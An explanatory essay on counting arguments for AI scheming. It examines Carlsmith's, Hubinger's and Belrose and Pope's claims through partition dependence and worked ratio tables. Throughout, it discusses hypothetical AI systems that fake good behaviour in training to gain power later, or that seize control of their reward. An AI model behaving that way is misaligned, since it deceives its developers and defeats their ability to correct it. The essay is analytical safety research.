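# How the way goals are divided up changes counting arguments about AI scheming

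## What is counted in the counting argument for scheming?

According to the counting argument for AI scheming, an advanced AI system that behaves well during training may well be doing so to gain power later, because a great many goals would give it a reason to act this way and only a few would lead it to do equally well for other reasons. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023), a report from the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, gives the version of the argument that critics quote. Whether the comparison holds up depends on what counts as a single goal and on whether each goal deserves the same probability.

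Developers start with a neural network, a large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. A parameter setting is one complete assignment of values to those numbers. An algorithm called stochastic gradient descent (SGD) changes the values a little at a time, in whatever direction increases a reward that developers attach to good behaviour. Training produces a parameter setting that gets high reward, but nobody writes a goal into it. Two settings can behave identically in every training situation and differently afterwards, so high reward alone doesn't determine what goal a system has.

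Carlsmith assumes that the systems in question have goals in a fairly full sense, meaning that they use a model of the world to make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. He doesn't think this assumption is innocuous, but he wants to keep the dispute about it separate. Here, a system's goal is what it ultimately aims at, not what it pursues only as a means.

He borrows a toy example from a 2019 paper by Evan Hubinger and colleagues. Developers are training a robot to go to location A, but its long-term goal is to be at location B. If it heads for B now, the training updates will change what it wants, so it goes to A until training is over and then visits B as often as it likes. This robot is a schemer, a model that performs well in training to gain power later for some other goal. The specific goal hardly matters, because power is useful for making paperclips as well as for getting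 to B.

### Four kinds of model that do well in training

Carlsmith sorts the models that would get high reward into four classes, one of which is schemers. He illustrates the classes with an example in which developers reward a model for getting gold coins "on the episode". An episode is, roughly, the stretch of time over which training pressures the model to care about the consequences of its actions. He also compares each class to an employee whose job is to engineer widgets.

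| Class | Its goal in the gold-coin case | A comparable employee |
|---|---|---|
| Training saint | Gold coins on the episode, exactly what training rewards | Wants to make the widget the company asked for |
| Misgeneralised non-training-gamer | Something that went along with the coins, such as gold things of any kind | Wants to make a somewhat different widget, which happens to get good reviews |
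| Reward-on-the-episode seeker | The reward itself | Wants good reviews for their own sake |
| Schemer | Something beyond the episode, such as paperclips over all time | Wants to compose music, and makes good widgets so that a brain-altering machine at work will leave that wish alone |

The name in the second row comes from "training-gaming". A model games its training when it understands how developers are training it and deliberately tries to do well in training. Reward seekers do this because they want reward itself, and schemers do it because reward leads to something else they want. Training saints and misgeneralised models pursue their goals directly and get reward as a result.

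The first two classes can behave identically during training. If coins are the only gold things around, a model that wants coins and a model that wants gold things will collect the same objects. Their behavior differs once gold cupcakes are easier to get than gold coins. The training saint still goes for the coins, while the other model goes for the cupcakes and loses reward.

A non-schemer is any high-reward model in the first three rows. Carlsmith grants that real systems may mix these motives, but he mostly reasons about the pure cases.

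### The premises

With the classes in place, the argument has four steps, which in paraphrase are:

1. A non-schemer that gets high reward needs a fairly specific goal. It has to want gold coins on the episode, or something that tracks them very closely, or the reward.
2. A schemer that gets high reward can have any of a very wide range of goals that reach beyond the episode: paperclips over all time, or staples, or happiness.
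3. In this sense there are "more" schemers than non-schemers among the models that do well in training.
4. So, other things equal, one should expect SGD to select a schemer.

The quotation marks around "more" are his.

Step 2 holds only if scheming is a good strategy for all those different goals. On the usual story, this requires that good performance prevents training from altering the goal, and that scheming later yields enough power in service of that goal to be worthwhile. Carlsmith has doubts about both. For instance, once all schemers behave alike in training, the reward no longer keeps any one schemer's goal fixed, so that goal might drift into a different schemer's goal. This doesn't matter in some fallback stories, but some of those require the model to have fairly specific values, such as wanting to survive even if its goals change. That makes the range of schemer goals much narrower.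 Which goals count as schemer goals therefore depends on a claim about which strategies work.

Carlsmith counts only the models that get high reward in training, and he claims that schemers outnumber the rest even among these. This improves on the older, cruder worry that aligned goals are a narrow target among all possible goals. The standard reply to that worry is that most arrangements of car parts aren't a car either, yet engineers build cars because they don't choose arrangements at random. Carlsmith allows for this by counting only models that training has already selected.

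Carlsmith thinks that a large part of the case for expecting schemers depends on some version of this count. In summing up his report, he says that three other arguments rely on it: that training might happen to produce a schemer's goal on its own, that some such goal will be close to wherever the model is when it starts to understand its situation, and that the simplest goal will probably be a schemer's, since schemers have so many possible goals.

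### From a number to a probability

Getting from step 3, which is about how many schemers there are, to step 4, which is about how likely one is, takes an additional assumption. The assumption is easy to miss because it is so harmless in familiar cases.

The principle of indifference assigns equal probability to possibilities when nothing known favours one over another. Applied to the six faces of a die, it gives each face a probability of one sixth. But if the possible results are described as "six" and "not six", the same principle gives a six a probability of one half, which is plainly wrong. With a die the mistake is obvious, because the faces are physically alike and "not six" covers five of them. The principle doesn't specify that faces are what should be counted, and we know to count them because we know about dice.

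Carlsmith considers two ways to supply the missing assumption for AI models. The first is that SGD is about equally likely to produce any individual high-reward model, so schemers get most of the probability because there are more of them. He doubts this because the classes of model differ in ways that might matter to SGD. The second is that SGD may well favour some models, but we don't know which, so "knowing nothing else" we treat them all as equally likely to be favoured. This second version is the principle of indifference, and it is a claim about our ignorance. Experiments could in principle refute the first version, because it is a claim about a physical process.

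Critics of the argument dispute the step, and arguments about topics other than scheming seem to rely on it too. The post *counting arguments in ai safety* describes many arguments about future AI systems as resting implicitly on something like a uniform prior (equal probabilities, before any evidence) over those systems' goals. It concedes that not knowing the goals is a reason to be uncertain about them, but calls the resulting intuition that doom is highly probable "deceptively compelling".

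A calculation by Carlsmith shows how much the assumption matters. He imagines 2¹⁰⁰ schemer goals for every non-schemer goal, a ratio he says he made up. A uniform draw would then almost certainly pick a schemer. But if one step of gradient descent can cut the remaining goals at least in half, a hundred steps that favour non-schemers are enough to cancel that ratio, and a large training run may have more than a million steps. This requires SGD to favour non-schemers, and counting goals can't establish whether it does.

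These worries lead him to separate two arguments. The strict counting argument goes straight from "there are more schemers that perform well" to "absent further argument, SGD probably selects one". The hazy counting argument is that there seem to be lots of ways to end up a schemer and still get high reward, so the possibility deserves substantive weight unless there is some strong additional story about why training would avoid them. He finds the hazy argument more persuasive, though he calls it unprincipled and informal.

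Carlsmith puts the probability of scheming at about 25 percent for a goal-directed, somewhat better than human-level system that understands its own situation and was trained with baseline methods. He describes the figure as a number from his gut, and he doesn't derive it from either version of the counting argument.

### Items, measures and divisions

It is hard to say what is being counted. Steps 1 and 2 are about goals, but step 3 is about schemers, which are models. Carlsmith refers to "individual models" when he discusses the uniform draw, and to parameter settings in a footnote. Counting goals, models or parameter settings could give different answers. Many parameter settings can produce the same behaviour, and presumably many can share a goal, so one goal might belong to a huge number of settings and another to a handful.

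In the footnote, Carlsmith writes that the space of possible goals "isn't very well-defined" and seems to be infinite in a way that requires a measure instead of a count. He uses "count" loosely to mean such a measure, which is a rule that assigns sizes to collections, including infinite ones. For example, the numbers between 0 and 10 can be paired off exactly with the numbers between 0 and 1, but the first interval is ten times as long, and length is a measure. So "more" in step 3 has no definite meaning without a measure for goals, and Carlsmith doesn't supply one. He does point out that the number of parameter settings on a real computer is finite, which would allow a literal count. But that would be a count of settings, and to learn anything about schemers from it, one would still have to say which settings have which goals.

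One way to count possible goals is to sort them into groups and count the groups. A division (philosophers usually say "partition") sorts all the possible goals so that each falls in exactly one group, called a cell. Each cell counts once, however many goals it contains. The grain of a division is how finely it separates goals. Splitting cells makes the division finer, and merging them, also known as coarse-graining, makes it coarser. The schemer share is the number of schemer cells divided by the total number of cells. This share makes sense only if no cell contains both schemer and non-schemer goals.

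An example from Carlsmith shows how the choice of division changes the probabilities, though he uses it to explain his hesitation about the strict argument and doesn't put it in these terms. Bob has gone out to eat, and nobody knows whether he prefers Mexican, Chinese or Thai food. His area has ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one. If each restaurant is a cell and all cells get equal probability, Bob is ten times as likely to be eating Chinese food as Mexican. If each cuisine is a cell, the two are equally likely. Carlsmith is tempted to move towards dividing by cuisine, because Bob might prefer Mexican food, in which case the number of Chinese restaurants wouldn't affect his choice much. He still thinks the number has some relevance, since having more restaurants raises the chance that one of them is very good.

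The same thing happens with goals. Sorting the high-reward goals into the four classes in the table, one cell each, gives schemers one quarter of the cells, which matches the 25 percent estimate only by coincidence. Splitting the schemer cell into paperclips, staples, happiness and everything else, while leaving the other three cells alone, raises the schemer share to four sevenths, even though nothing about any model or about training has changed.

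### Schemers and misaligned goals are different counts

An aligned goal is one that agrees with what the designers want, to some stated tolerance. Carlsmith warns against reading "non-schemer" as "aligned". A reward-on-the-episode seeker may try to seize control of the process that hands out the reward. A training saint wants exactly what training rewards, which is a problem if the developers rewarded the wrong thing. A misgeneralised model may miss the intended goal, as the cupcake collector does, but it might also misgeneralise from a badly chosen reward to something its designers like better.

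People can count either the schemer goals or the misaligned goals in the same collection of high-reward goals. Showing that nearly all the goals are misaligned would not establish what share are schemer goals, because most of the misaligned ones might be non-schemer goals. A small share of schemer goals also doesn't guarantee that the system has an aligned goal.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone, use the broader count in the online resources for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. On one page, *Why would an AI steer toward anything other than what it was …*, they ask why a system's aims would depart from its training, and their answer begins, "Because there are many ways to perform well in training." Their example is an AI trained to paint a barn red. It might end up preferring smooth, regular arm movements, approving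 looks from the owner, or bright colours, and would most likely have a whole collection of such preferences. Any of these could result in a red barn. What the AI would pursue if it became much smarter depends on which of them it has, and on that question their answer is "Who knows!"

They give no ratio or explicit probabilities, and they aren't writing specifically about schemers. An AI with a taste for bright colours may be misaligned, since its owner wanted a red barn and it might prefer to paint the whole street orange. It is a schemer only if the taste reaches beyond the episode, the AI understands that it is in training, and it paints the barn red now so that it will have the power to indulge the taste later. The barn example doesn't show how many of the possible ways to perform well in training meet those conditions.

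## How far can the ratio move when goals are split or merged?

Splitting one schemer cell into four raised the schemer share from one quarter to four sevenths. The share can move much further, as a short list of goals shows.

Suppose that only twelve goals would get high reward in Carlsmith's gold-coin training. Three are non-schemer goals, one from each of his non-schemer classes: gold coins on the episode, gold things of any kind on the episode, and reward on the episode. The other nine are schemer goals, all pursued over all time: paperclips, staples, gold coins, happiness, knowledge, friendship, reward, the AI's own survival and computing power. Carlsmith mentions paperclips, staples and happiness. He would also class a model that wants reward over all time as a schemer if that goal led it to game its training for the sake of power. The other five are there to fill out the list.

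Suppose also that none of these twelve goals can be split further. The principle of indifference gives every cell the same probability, so the schemer share is also the probability of getting a schemer.

| How the goals are divided | Non-schemer cells | Schemer cells | Schemer share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every goal separate | 3 | 9 | 9/12 = 75% |
| Non-schemer goals merged into one cell | 1 | 9 | 9/10 = 90% |
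| Schemer goals merged into one cell | 3 | 1 | 1/4 = 25% |
| Both sides merged | 1 | 1 | 1/2 = 50% |

Milder changes than merging a whole side into one cell also move the share. Someone might sort the nine schemer goals by subject into objects (paperclips, staples, gold coins), human lives (happiness, knowledge, friendship) and the AI's own situation (reward, survival, computing power). That leaves three schemer cells and three non-schemer cells, for a schemer share of 50 percent. Merging only paperclips and staples, as office supplies, gives 8/11, or about 73 percent.

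Sorting all twelve goals by subject would put gold coins on the episode and gold coins over all time in the same cell, which would leave the schemer share undefined. The results below cover only divisions that keep episode goals and all-time goals in separate cells.

### The highest and lowest possible shares

Suppose there are n non-schemer goals and m schemer goals at the finest level. A division sorts the non-schemer goals into cells and the schemer goals into separate cells. The number of non-schemer cells, a, can be any whole number from 1 to n, and the number of schemer cells, b, can be any whole number from 1 to m. The schemer share of cells is b/(a + b), which equals 1/(1 + a/b), so it rises when b goes up and falls when a goes up.

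The lowest share therefore comes from merging all the schemer goals and keeping the non-schemer goals separate, which gives 1/(n + 1). The highest comes from doing the reverse, which gives m/(m + 1). With nine schemer goals and three non-schemer goals, these shares are 25 and 90 percent, both of which are in the table. Including these two, the 27 combinations of a and b produce 20 different shares.

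The lower limit depends only on the number of non-schemer goals, and the upper limit only on the number of schemer goals, so a longer list of schemer goals raises only the upper limit. This is awkward for an argument that relies on the list being very long. In Carlsmith's invented case of 2¹⁰⁰ schemer goals for every non-schemer goal, suppose there is just one non-schemer goal. The schemer share is almost 100 percent if every goal is counted separately and 50 percent if the schemer goals are merged into one. It can't go lower, because there is only one non-schemer goal.

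### Splitting both sides

With every goal separate, there are nine schemer cells and three non-schemer cells, so the odds of schemer to non-schemer cells are 3 to 1. If the twelve goals aren't the finest level, each schemer goal can be split further by how long the AI wants the result to last: a thousand years, a million years or forever. That gives 27 schemer cells to three non-schemer cells, so the odds rise to 9 to 1. Splitting every schemer cell into k parts multiplies the odds by k, and splitting every non-schemer cell into k parts divides them by k, because each split changes only one of the two counts.

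If every cell on both sides splits into the same number of parts, the odds don't change. For example, each of the twelve goals might come in two versions, one for an AI that prefers to work alone and one for an AI that prefers company. That makes 18 schemer cells and six non-schemer cells, so the schemer share is still 75 percent. The odds also stay the same if cells split into different numbers of parts, as long as the average is the same on both sides. If schemer cells split into four parts on average and non-schemer cells into two, the odds double.

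Detail alone therefore doesn't bias a list of goals. The share of schemers changes only when one side's goals are split more finely than the other's, though the imbalance doesn't have to be enormous to change the share a lot. Splitting each schemer goal into 33 versions raises the share from 75 to 99 percent, and splitting each non-schemer goal into 297 versions lowers it from 75 to 1 percent.

There might be no limit to how finely goals can be divided. An AI that wants paperclips could want them to be 30 millimetres long, or 30.1, or 30.01, and so on. If schemer and non-schemer goals can both be split without limit, the schemer share can be any fraction between 0 and 1, but not 0 or 1 themselves, because each side must have at least one cell. Sorting the schemer goals into p cells and the non-schemer goals into q − p cells gives a share of p/q, so 37 schemer cells and 63 non-schemer cells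 give a share of 37 percent. If the schemer goals can be split without limit but there are only n non-schemer goals, the share can get arbitrarily close to 1 but can't fall below 1/(n + 1).

### Countries and colours

Philosophers call this problem partition dependence, and it is much older than the debate about AI. The economist John Maynard Keynes, who named the principle of indifference, described the problem in *A Treatise on Probability* (1921). Suppose we know nothing about the size or population of any country. By the principle of indifference, a man is then as likely to live in Great Britain as in France, and as likely to live in Ireland as in France. He is also as likely to live in the British Isles as in France. But the British Isles are Great Britain and Ireland, so the first two judgments make him twice as likely to live there as in France.

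If he can only live in France, Great Britain or Ireland, the probability that he lives in the British Isles is two thirds when Great Britain and Ireland are counted separately and one half when they are counted as one place. These are the limits from the formulas above, with France as the one goal on one side and Great Britain and Ireland as the two goals on the other.

Keynes rejects the reply that the British Isles really are more likely because we know they have two parts. He argues that if we have no evidence about how big the parts are, the number of names we know for them isn't evidence about where people live. The same objection applies to paperclips and staples. Our ability to name many things a schemer might want reflects our vocabulary, and it would take a further argument to show that it is evidence about what training produces.

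In another of Keynes's examples, we know nothing about the colour of a book. If we treat "red" and "not red" as equally likely, red has a probability of one half, and the same reasoning gives one half for black and one half for blue. A book can't be wholly two colours at once, so the probabilities should add up to at most 1, but as the university course text *HPS 0628 Paradox* shows, they add up to at least 3/2. The error comes from using three different divisions, each of which merges all the other colours into one cell.

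The AI researchers Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope extend this to any event in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024). Merging outcomes until only two are left gives any event a 50 percent chance, since "either it happens or it doesn't". The last row of the table shows this for the event that training produces a schemer.

### Why the fault lies in the rule

Splitting or merging goals changes the ratio of counts but not the probability of a schemer, because the probability that one of several mutually exclusive things happens is the sum of their separate probabilities. Suppose training has a 40 percent chance of producing the goal of gold coins on the episode, 20 percent for gold things on the episode, 10 percent for reward on the episode, and 30 percent for the nine schemer goals combined. If we merge the schemer goals, the merged cell has a probability of 30 percent. If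 we split paperclips into long and short ones, the probabilities of the two parts add up to the probability paperclips had. The probability of a schemer is therefore 30 percent in all four rows of the table.

The principle of indifference instead gives a new distribution for each division of the goals. In the first row of the table, staples have a probability of one twelfth. In the third row, all nine schemer goals together have a probability of one quarter, only three times as much. Each row is a valid distribution on its own, but someone with no reason to prefer either division would have to accept both, and would then believe that the probability of a schemer is both 75 percent and 25 percent.

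In the comments under Belrose and Pope's essay, one reader points out that counting works for a lottery because every ticket has the same chance, and asks what counting contributes when some possibilities are much more probable than others. Another answers that you multiply the number by the relative probability. Weighting the count this way removes the dependence on how goals are divided, because a merged goal gets the total weight of the goals it combines. But the weights have to come from somewhere else, and once we have them, the number of goals adds no information.

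Belrose and Pope say the contradictions have persuaded most philosophers that the principle is false. Their source, the philosopher Michael Huemer, more cautiously calls this "probably the dominant response". Belrose and Pope conclude that the counting argument fails from the start, which seems right for the strict version of the argument.

Partition dependence doesn't show that scheming is improbable, though. Belrose and Pope put the chance that scheming emerges spontaneously at perhaps 0.1 percent or less. A schemer share of 0.1 percent would itself require dividing goals into 999 non-schemer cells for each schemer cell. Their estimate has to rest on their other arguments, which are about how neural networks learn.

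### Would the finest division settle it?

One way to avoid the contradictions is to apply the principle only once, to the finest division, and add those probabilities to get the others. Keynes proposes something close to this. He traces the contradictions to cells that contain different numbers of smaller units. For example, the British Isles contain two countries, while France is one. Under his rule, the principle doesn't apply to a pair of alternatives if we know that either one can be split into further possible, mutually exclusive alternatives of the same form.

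Keynes applies this to a bag of four balls, each black or white. If the five possible numbers of black balls are equally likely, the probability that exactly two are black is 20 percent. If the sixteen ways of colouring the individual balls are equally likely, it is 37.5 percent, because six of them have two black balls. Keynes accepts only the second method, because there are more ways to get two black balls than one, and the first method ignores this even though we know it.

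For the twelve goals, Keynes's rule would allow only the first row of the table. The answer would be 75 percent, but only because we assumed that the twelve goals don't split. Keynes admits that his rule doesn't help when there are no smallest units, as with a range of values, which always contains smaller ranges. "Wants staples over all time" looks more like a range than a ball, because some AIs might want steel staples and others plastic ones, and each of those goals splits again by size.

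One could instead treat the network's parameter settings as the smallest units, since there are finitely many of them. In the discussion under *counting arguments in ai safety*, one commenter imagines every possible parameter setting of an enormous network. The commenter says that some fraction of these would be superintelligent, and a vanishingly small fraction of those would be friendly. The original poster agrees that this is a more reasonable place to start, but compares it with biology. The poster supposes that, of all the DNA sequences that would produce an animal at least as intelligent as a mouse, most would produce blobs of brain and hardly any would produce an animal with legs, yet it isn't hard to create a selection process that favours legs.

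Nobody has counted those sequences, so the comparison is only an illustration. Belrose and Pope make the same point with dice, which anyone can check. We could describe how a die comes to rest by three angles, one for each axis it turns about, each between 0 and 360 degrees. This divides the outcomes far more finely than the six faces do. But if we spread probability evenly over the angles, the die should often come to rest balanced on an edge or a corner, and it almost never does.

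A defender of the principle can fairly reply that it doesn't apply to dice, because we know how they behave. That answers the counterexample to the principle but doesn't help the repair. The dice still show that going to a finer level needn't bring us closer to the right probabilities.

### Counting the divisions

Even if no way of dividing up goals is the right one, most of them may give the same answer. A commenter in the same discussion makes this reply about friendly goals in general, saying that one could spread one's uncertainty over many spaces, and that minds that value human happiness take up a large share of almost none of them. The post's author answers that this is "just a counting argument about counting arguments".

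We can test the reply on the twelve goals. The three non-schemer goals can be sorted into cells in five ways and the nine schemer goals in 21,147 ways, which gives 105,735 divisions that keep the two groups apart. Schemers have more than half of the cells in 101,685 of these, or about 96 percent. But this count gives every division equal weight, which is the principle of indifference again. If we instead count the 27 possible combinations of schemer and non-schemer cell totals, schemers have the majority in 21 of them, or 78 percent. In the table, they have it in two of the four rows.

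These figures favor schemers, so the commenter has a point. With nine schemer goals and three non-schemer goals, schemers are in the minority only under somewhat unusual divisions. But this result comes entirely from the list we started with. If the list had contained nine non-schemer goals and three schemer goals, the same calculation would put non-schemers in the majority in 96 percent of the divisions.

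## Do the arguments count both sides equally finely?

Published arguments also depend on what goes into the list of goals, but the choices are harder to see because nobody writes out the full list. Critics say these arguments count each schemer goal separately but count the alternatives as one.

### One Christ and many Pascals

Evan Hubinger's 2022 talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?* includes a tally of this kind. Hubinger, the AI safety researcher whose 2019 paper gave Carlsmith the robot example, argues that ordinary training will probably produce schemers, which he calls deceptively aligned models. He assumes training becomes so thorough that a model can do well only if it fully understands what its developers want. Models that get through such training can still have different reasons for doing what the developers want. He illustrates these reasons with an analogy he credits to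 Buck Shlegeris.

Suppose you are the Christian God and want humans who follow the Bible. Jesus Christ follows it because he already wants exactly what you want. Martin Luther follows it because he wants to do whatever the Bible says, so he studies it closely. Blaise Pascal, famous for his wager, doesn't much care about the Bible but follows it to the letter because he fears hell.

A Christ model has the developers' objective built into it, much like Carlsmith's training saint. A Luther model has something more like a pointer, such as "whatever this person tells me to do", and works out the objective from there, while a Pascal model is a schemer.

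Hubinger then estimates how many of each there are. He thinks there is "essentially only one" Christ, because there is only one way to copy God's internal structure. There are more Luthers, because a Luther can point to either of two Bibles with the same text. There are a huge number of Pascals, who can care about anything in the world as long as they care about it over the long term and expect punishment if they disobey.

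These counts use different standards for when two models are distinct. Two Luthers who behave identically count separately if they rely on different copies of the Bible. By that standard there should be many Christs too, because a network could store the same objective in different places or compute it in different ways. Pascals count separately when they have different goals, such as stamps and paperclips. By that standard the count should also include non-scheming models whose goals differ slightly from what the developers want.

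Hubinger leaves out these near misses because he assumes that developers keep adding situations designed to expose a slightly wrong goal, so every near miss eventually loses reward. Real training would presumably leave some undetected, and each of those would be another non-schemer to count.

A comment under *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, apparently by the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, draws an even starker contrast between a long list of possible goals, starting with AARDVARK and ABACUS, and a list with one entry, HELPFULNESS. In effect, this gives each word in the dictionary its own cell. The dictionary also contains obedience, usefulness, service and deference, and a model with any of these goals might do well in training. But adding such words to the second list would still leave it with only a few entries, compared with tens of thousands in the first.

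Describing goals in more than single words could lengthen the list that includes helpfulness. Helpfulness to whoever is typing is a different goal from helpfulness to the company that owns the system, and both differ from helpfulness that stops short of lying. But the other list would grow too, because a goal about aardvarks in zoos is different from a goal about aardvarks in the wild.

Byrnes also describes the argument in a second way, which he considers equivalent. "The goal is" is a shorter string than "The goal is helpfulness", and if nothing specific follows "is", whatever random bits are in memory there will become the goal. On this reading, the list of words is shorthand for giving more weight to goals that can be specified more briefly, and the number of words on it matters less than it seems to.

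### Why don't networks overfit?

Belrose and Pope test this style of reasoning on a question with a known answer, which is whether a trained network will overfit, getting its training examples right and new examples wrong. Their parody follows Carlsmith's steps. A network that generalises to new examples has to implement a fairly specific function, while one that overfits can do almost anything on them. So there are "more" networks that overfit, and other things equal, we should expect SGD to select one.

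Belrose and Pope write that before deep learning, researchers commonly made a similar assumption, that a model with more parameters than data points would overfit. A popular 2006 textbook illustrated the point with polynomial curves. Infinitely many curves pass through any given set of data points, and almost all of them are terrible at predicting new points.

Belrose and Pope's numerical example uses a 2022 experiment in which Caballero and colleagues trained a network to add two four-digit numbers. There are 10,000 × 10,000 = 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible sums. A function here is a table that gives one answer, right or wrong, to every problem. There are 19,999 to the power of 100 million such functions, a number with about 430 million digits. The network trained on 992 problems, and counting only the functions that answer those correctly shortens the number by only about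 4,300 digits.

Hardly any of the functions that fit the training data can add. Belrose and Pope tried to calculate the fraction that would get more than half of the other problems right, but their software rounded it to zero. Calculated with logarithms, it is roughly one in 10 to the power of 185 million. If SGD picked at random from the functions that fit the training data, nobody would ever see a network learn addition this way, yet networks do generalise on this task. The count also implies that bigger networks, which can represent more functions, should generalise worse, but in practice wider networks usually generalise better.

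Belrose and Pope conclude that "more" does not imply "more likely", for either overfitting or scheming. The overfitting parody refutes any argument that assigns every function the same probability. Whether it also refutes the argument for scheming depends on whether that argument relies on counting functions.

### Functions or parameter settings?

Hubinger thinks the parody miscounts. In the discussion of the essay, he poses a puzzle about data points that lie on a straight line. The faulty argument is that a learner will probably memorise the points, because there is only one way to implement the line but many ways to memorise, since a learner that memorises can do anything away from the points. By Belrose and Pope's account, the mistake is to treat the more numerous option as the more probable one. Hubinger defends that inference and thinks the mistake is the claim that there is only one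 way to implement the line. Many programs implement it, because you can add any number of comments or other bits that do nothing to the simplest one.

For example, suppose every program is 100 bits long, the rule for the line takes up 20 bits, and a table of the data points takes up 60. A program that uses the rule has 80 spare bits, which can hold anything, so 2⁸⁰ programs draw the line. A program that uses the table has 40 bits left to determine what it does at new points, so 2⁴⁰ programs memorise. If each of those does something different at the new points, there are 2⁴⁰ memorising behaviours, about a trillion, and only one that follows the line. Counting behaviours therefore favours memorising by about a trillion to one, while counting programs favours the line by the same ratio.

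Each count is even by its own standard, since one gives a cell to each behaviour and the other gives a cell to each program. The parody is uneven only if programs, or something like them, are the right things to count. Hubinger's analysis uses a universal prior, which assigns probabilities to all possible programs and favours short ones. One of the essay's authors objected that there is no reason to expect this reasoning to apply to neural networks. Hubinger replied that he used the formalism to show a mistake in the parody, and that it wasn't his real reason for expecting deceptive alignment.

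The AI researcher Alex Turner then pointed out that a draft of the essay had said the error was counting functions instead of parameter settings, and asked Hubinger whether this changed his view. Hubinger said he would be much happier with that version. He wrote that the counting arguments he likes "are and always have been about parameterizations rather than functions", and agreed that a count of functions wouldn't work.

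Turner asked how that could be true when Hubinger had said there is "only one saint". Hubinger's talk uses "saint", a term it credits to the researcher Ajeya Cotra, for a model that really is trying to do the right thing. The remark matches what the talk says about Christs. Turner argued that it makes no sense as a claim about parameter settings, because networks have internal symmetries. Swapping two units in a layer, along with their connections, gives a new parameter setting with exactly the same behaviour. A layer of 1,000 units can be ordered in about 10²⁵⁶⁷ ways. In many networks, you can also multiply the numbers that feed into a unit by any positive factor and divide the ones that lead out of it by the same factor without changing what the network does. If parameters can be any real numbers, a single saint has uncountably many settings.

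Hubinger answered that he made the remark in a talk while explaining an argument at a very high level. He also disputed "uncountably many", since he usually prefers to assume a cap on total computation, which makes the number finite.

Turner is right that "only one" can't be a count of parameter settings. But the symmetries he mentions don't favour either side. A schemer with the same architecture also has a layer of 1,000 units, and reordering them multiplies the number of schemer settings by the same factor. The ratio would change only if one class had more room for variation than the other after allowing for these symmetries.

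The transcript gives Hubinger some support. Right after counting the Pascals, he says that you probably have to fix fewer bits to specify one, and then he compares the simplest objective in each class. That argument is about description length, which is at least related to the number of programs. But it barely relies on the list of things a Pascal might want, and it leaves the claim about parameter settings without a count to support it.

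Turner also pointed out that Hubinger had said elsewhere that we don't know enough about parameter settings to make counting arguments over them. Hubinger answered that he uses the most realistic prior he can reason about, such as one that favours small circuits or fast computations. In the talk, he concedes that favouring fast computations counts against schemers, because a schemer has to do extra reasoning to work out that it should play along.

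Carlsmith's argument can't simply borrow this defence, because his premises are about goals and he has no measure for them.

### Splitting the saint

If schemer goals include both paperclips and staples, the other side deserves the same treatment. Carlsmith's training saint wants gold coins on the episode, and that description leaves a good deal open:

- It might value a coin collected late as much as one collected early, or slightly less, or much less.
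- It might care only about coins, or also a little about finishing quickly, or a little about not knocking things over.
- It might or might not count gold-plated coins, and might or might not count coins worn smooth, which makes four possible borders for the concept "gold coin".
- It might or might not refuse to take coins from other players.

These choices combine into 3 × 3 × 4 × 2 = 72 versions of the goal. Models with some of these goals might count as misgeneralised instead of as saints, depending on what the reward would have been in cases that never arose. None of the models is a schemer, because none cares about anything beyond the episode.

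Carlsmith's other non-schemer goals can also be subdivided. Hubinger points out in his talk that wanting "reward" could mean wanting a high output from the mathematical function that computes it or a high value in particular transistors. He also lists variants of the Luther, whose pointer might lead to whatever is encoded in a certain computer, whatever a certain human says, or "whatever Bob the head of the company says".

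Suppose for simplicity that each of the twelve goals can split in the same 72 ways.

| Goals split into 72 versions | Non-schemer cells | Schemer cells | Schemer share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 9 | 75% |
| Gold coins on the episode | 74 | 9 | 11% |
| All three non-schemer goals | 216 | 9 | 4% |
| All twelve goals | 216 | 648 | 75% |

Lumping the saints together can clearly inflate the schemers' share. But correcting for lumping on both sides returns the share to where it started. The objection that the arguments divide one side more finely than the other therefore undermines the published ratios, but it doesn't show that a fair ratio would be lower.

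The last row also leaves out the effect of training. A saint's goal directly controls what it does, so a version that values coins much less if it gets them later might take one nearby coin, miss a large pile further off, and lose reward. A schemer with an equally odd attitude to paperclips behaves perfectly in training, so training doesn't remove it. Suppose training leaves only four of the 72 versions of each non-schemer goal, which makes 12 non-schemer cells. Suppose also that a model that refuses to take things from others won't scheme, which removes half of the schemer versions and leaves 324. The schemer share is then 324/336, or 96 percent.

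Schemers must also be patient. If only one of the three attitudes to delay makes it worth behaving well now to gain power later, 108 schemer cells remain, and their share is 90 percent.

Made-up survival rates like these can't settle how likely scheming is, but they stand for facts that don't depend on how we divide up goals, such as how many non-schemer variants training eliminates and whether impatient models would scheme. Carlsmith's claim that non-schemers need "fairly specific" goals is best read as a claim about such facts, and on that reading it doesn't depend on counting saints as a single category.

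### Goals that must meet many conditions

Someone who thinks acceptable goals are rare can argue for this in a way that still works when every category of goals is split equally finely. Suppose a goal is acceptable only if it meets k independent yes-or-no conditions. For example, an AI with that goal might have to care about people, care about their freedom, and recognise the right things as people. The conditions divide all possible goals into 2ᵏ cells, and only the cell that meets all of them is acceptable. That cell is 2⁻ᵏ of the total, and splitting every cell into the same number of parts doesn't change its share.

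With ten conditions the share is 1 in 1,024, and with twenty it is about one in a million. Hubinger measures the gap between deceptive and non-deceptive models in the same way when he says that alignment is "some number of bits underwater", where each bit is one halving. He thinks a gap of 10 bits might be easy to close, while 10,000 bits might require a fundamentally different way of training, and he says it is unclear which is closer to the truth.

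A commenter on *counting arguments in ai safety* guesses that a random neural network that was superintelligent would have one chance in 10⁹⁹⁹⁹ of being friendly. That is about the chance of meeting 33,000 independent yes-or-no conditions with even odds on each. The commenter, who says these are just the first numbers to come to mind, raises the chance to roughly 20 percent for a system built from a network already trained on a large body of data, and to perhaps 50 percent after further training. Even if we accept the tiny starting chance, almost all of the final probability comes from beliefs about training.

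The 2⁻ᵏ calculation also depends on which division we start from. "Evenly finer" means splitting each of the original 2ᵏ cells equally, and somebody has to choose those cells. Suppose we instead ask the questions in order and stop at the first "no". A goal that ignores people altogether has no particular attitude to their freedom, so there's a case for not dividing it further on that question. With twenty questions, this gives 21 cells, one for each place where the first "no" could come and one for goals that pass. The acceptable share is then 1 in 21 instead of about one in a million. A defender could reply that goals that ignore people differ in many other ways, as paperclips and staples do. That is true, but those differences would then have to go into the list of basic questions, and we would again have to decide which ones belong there.

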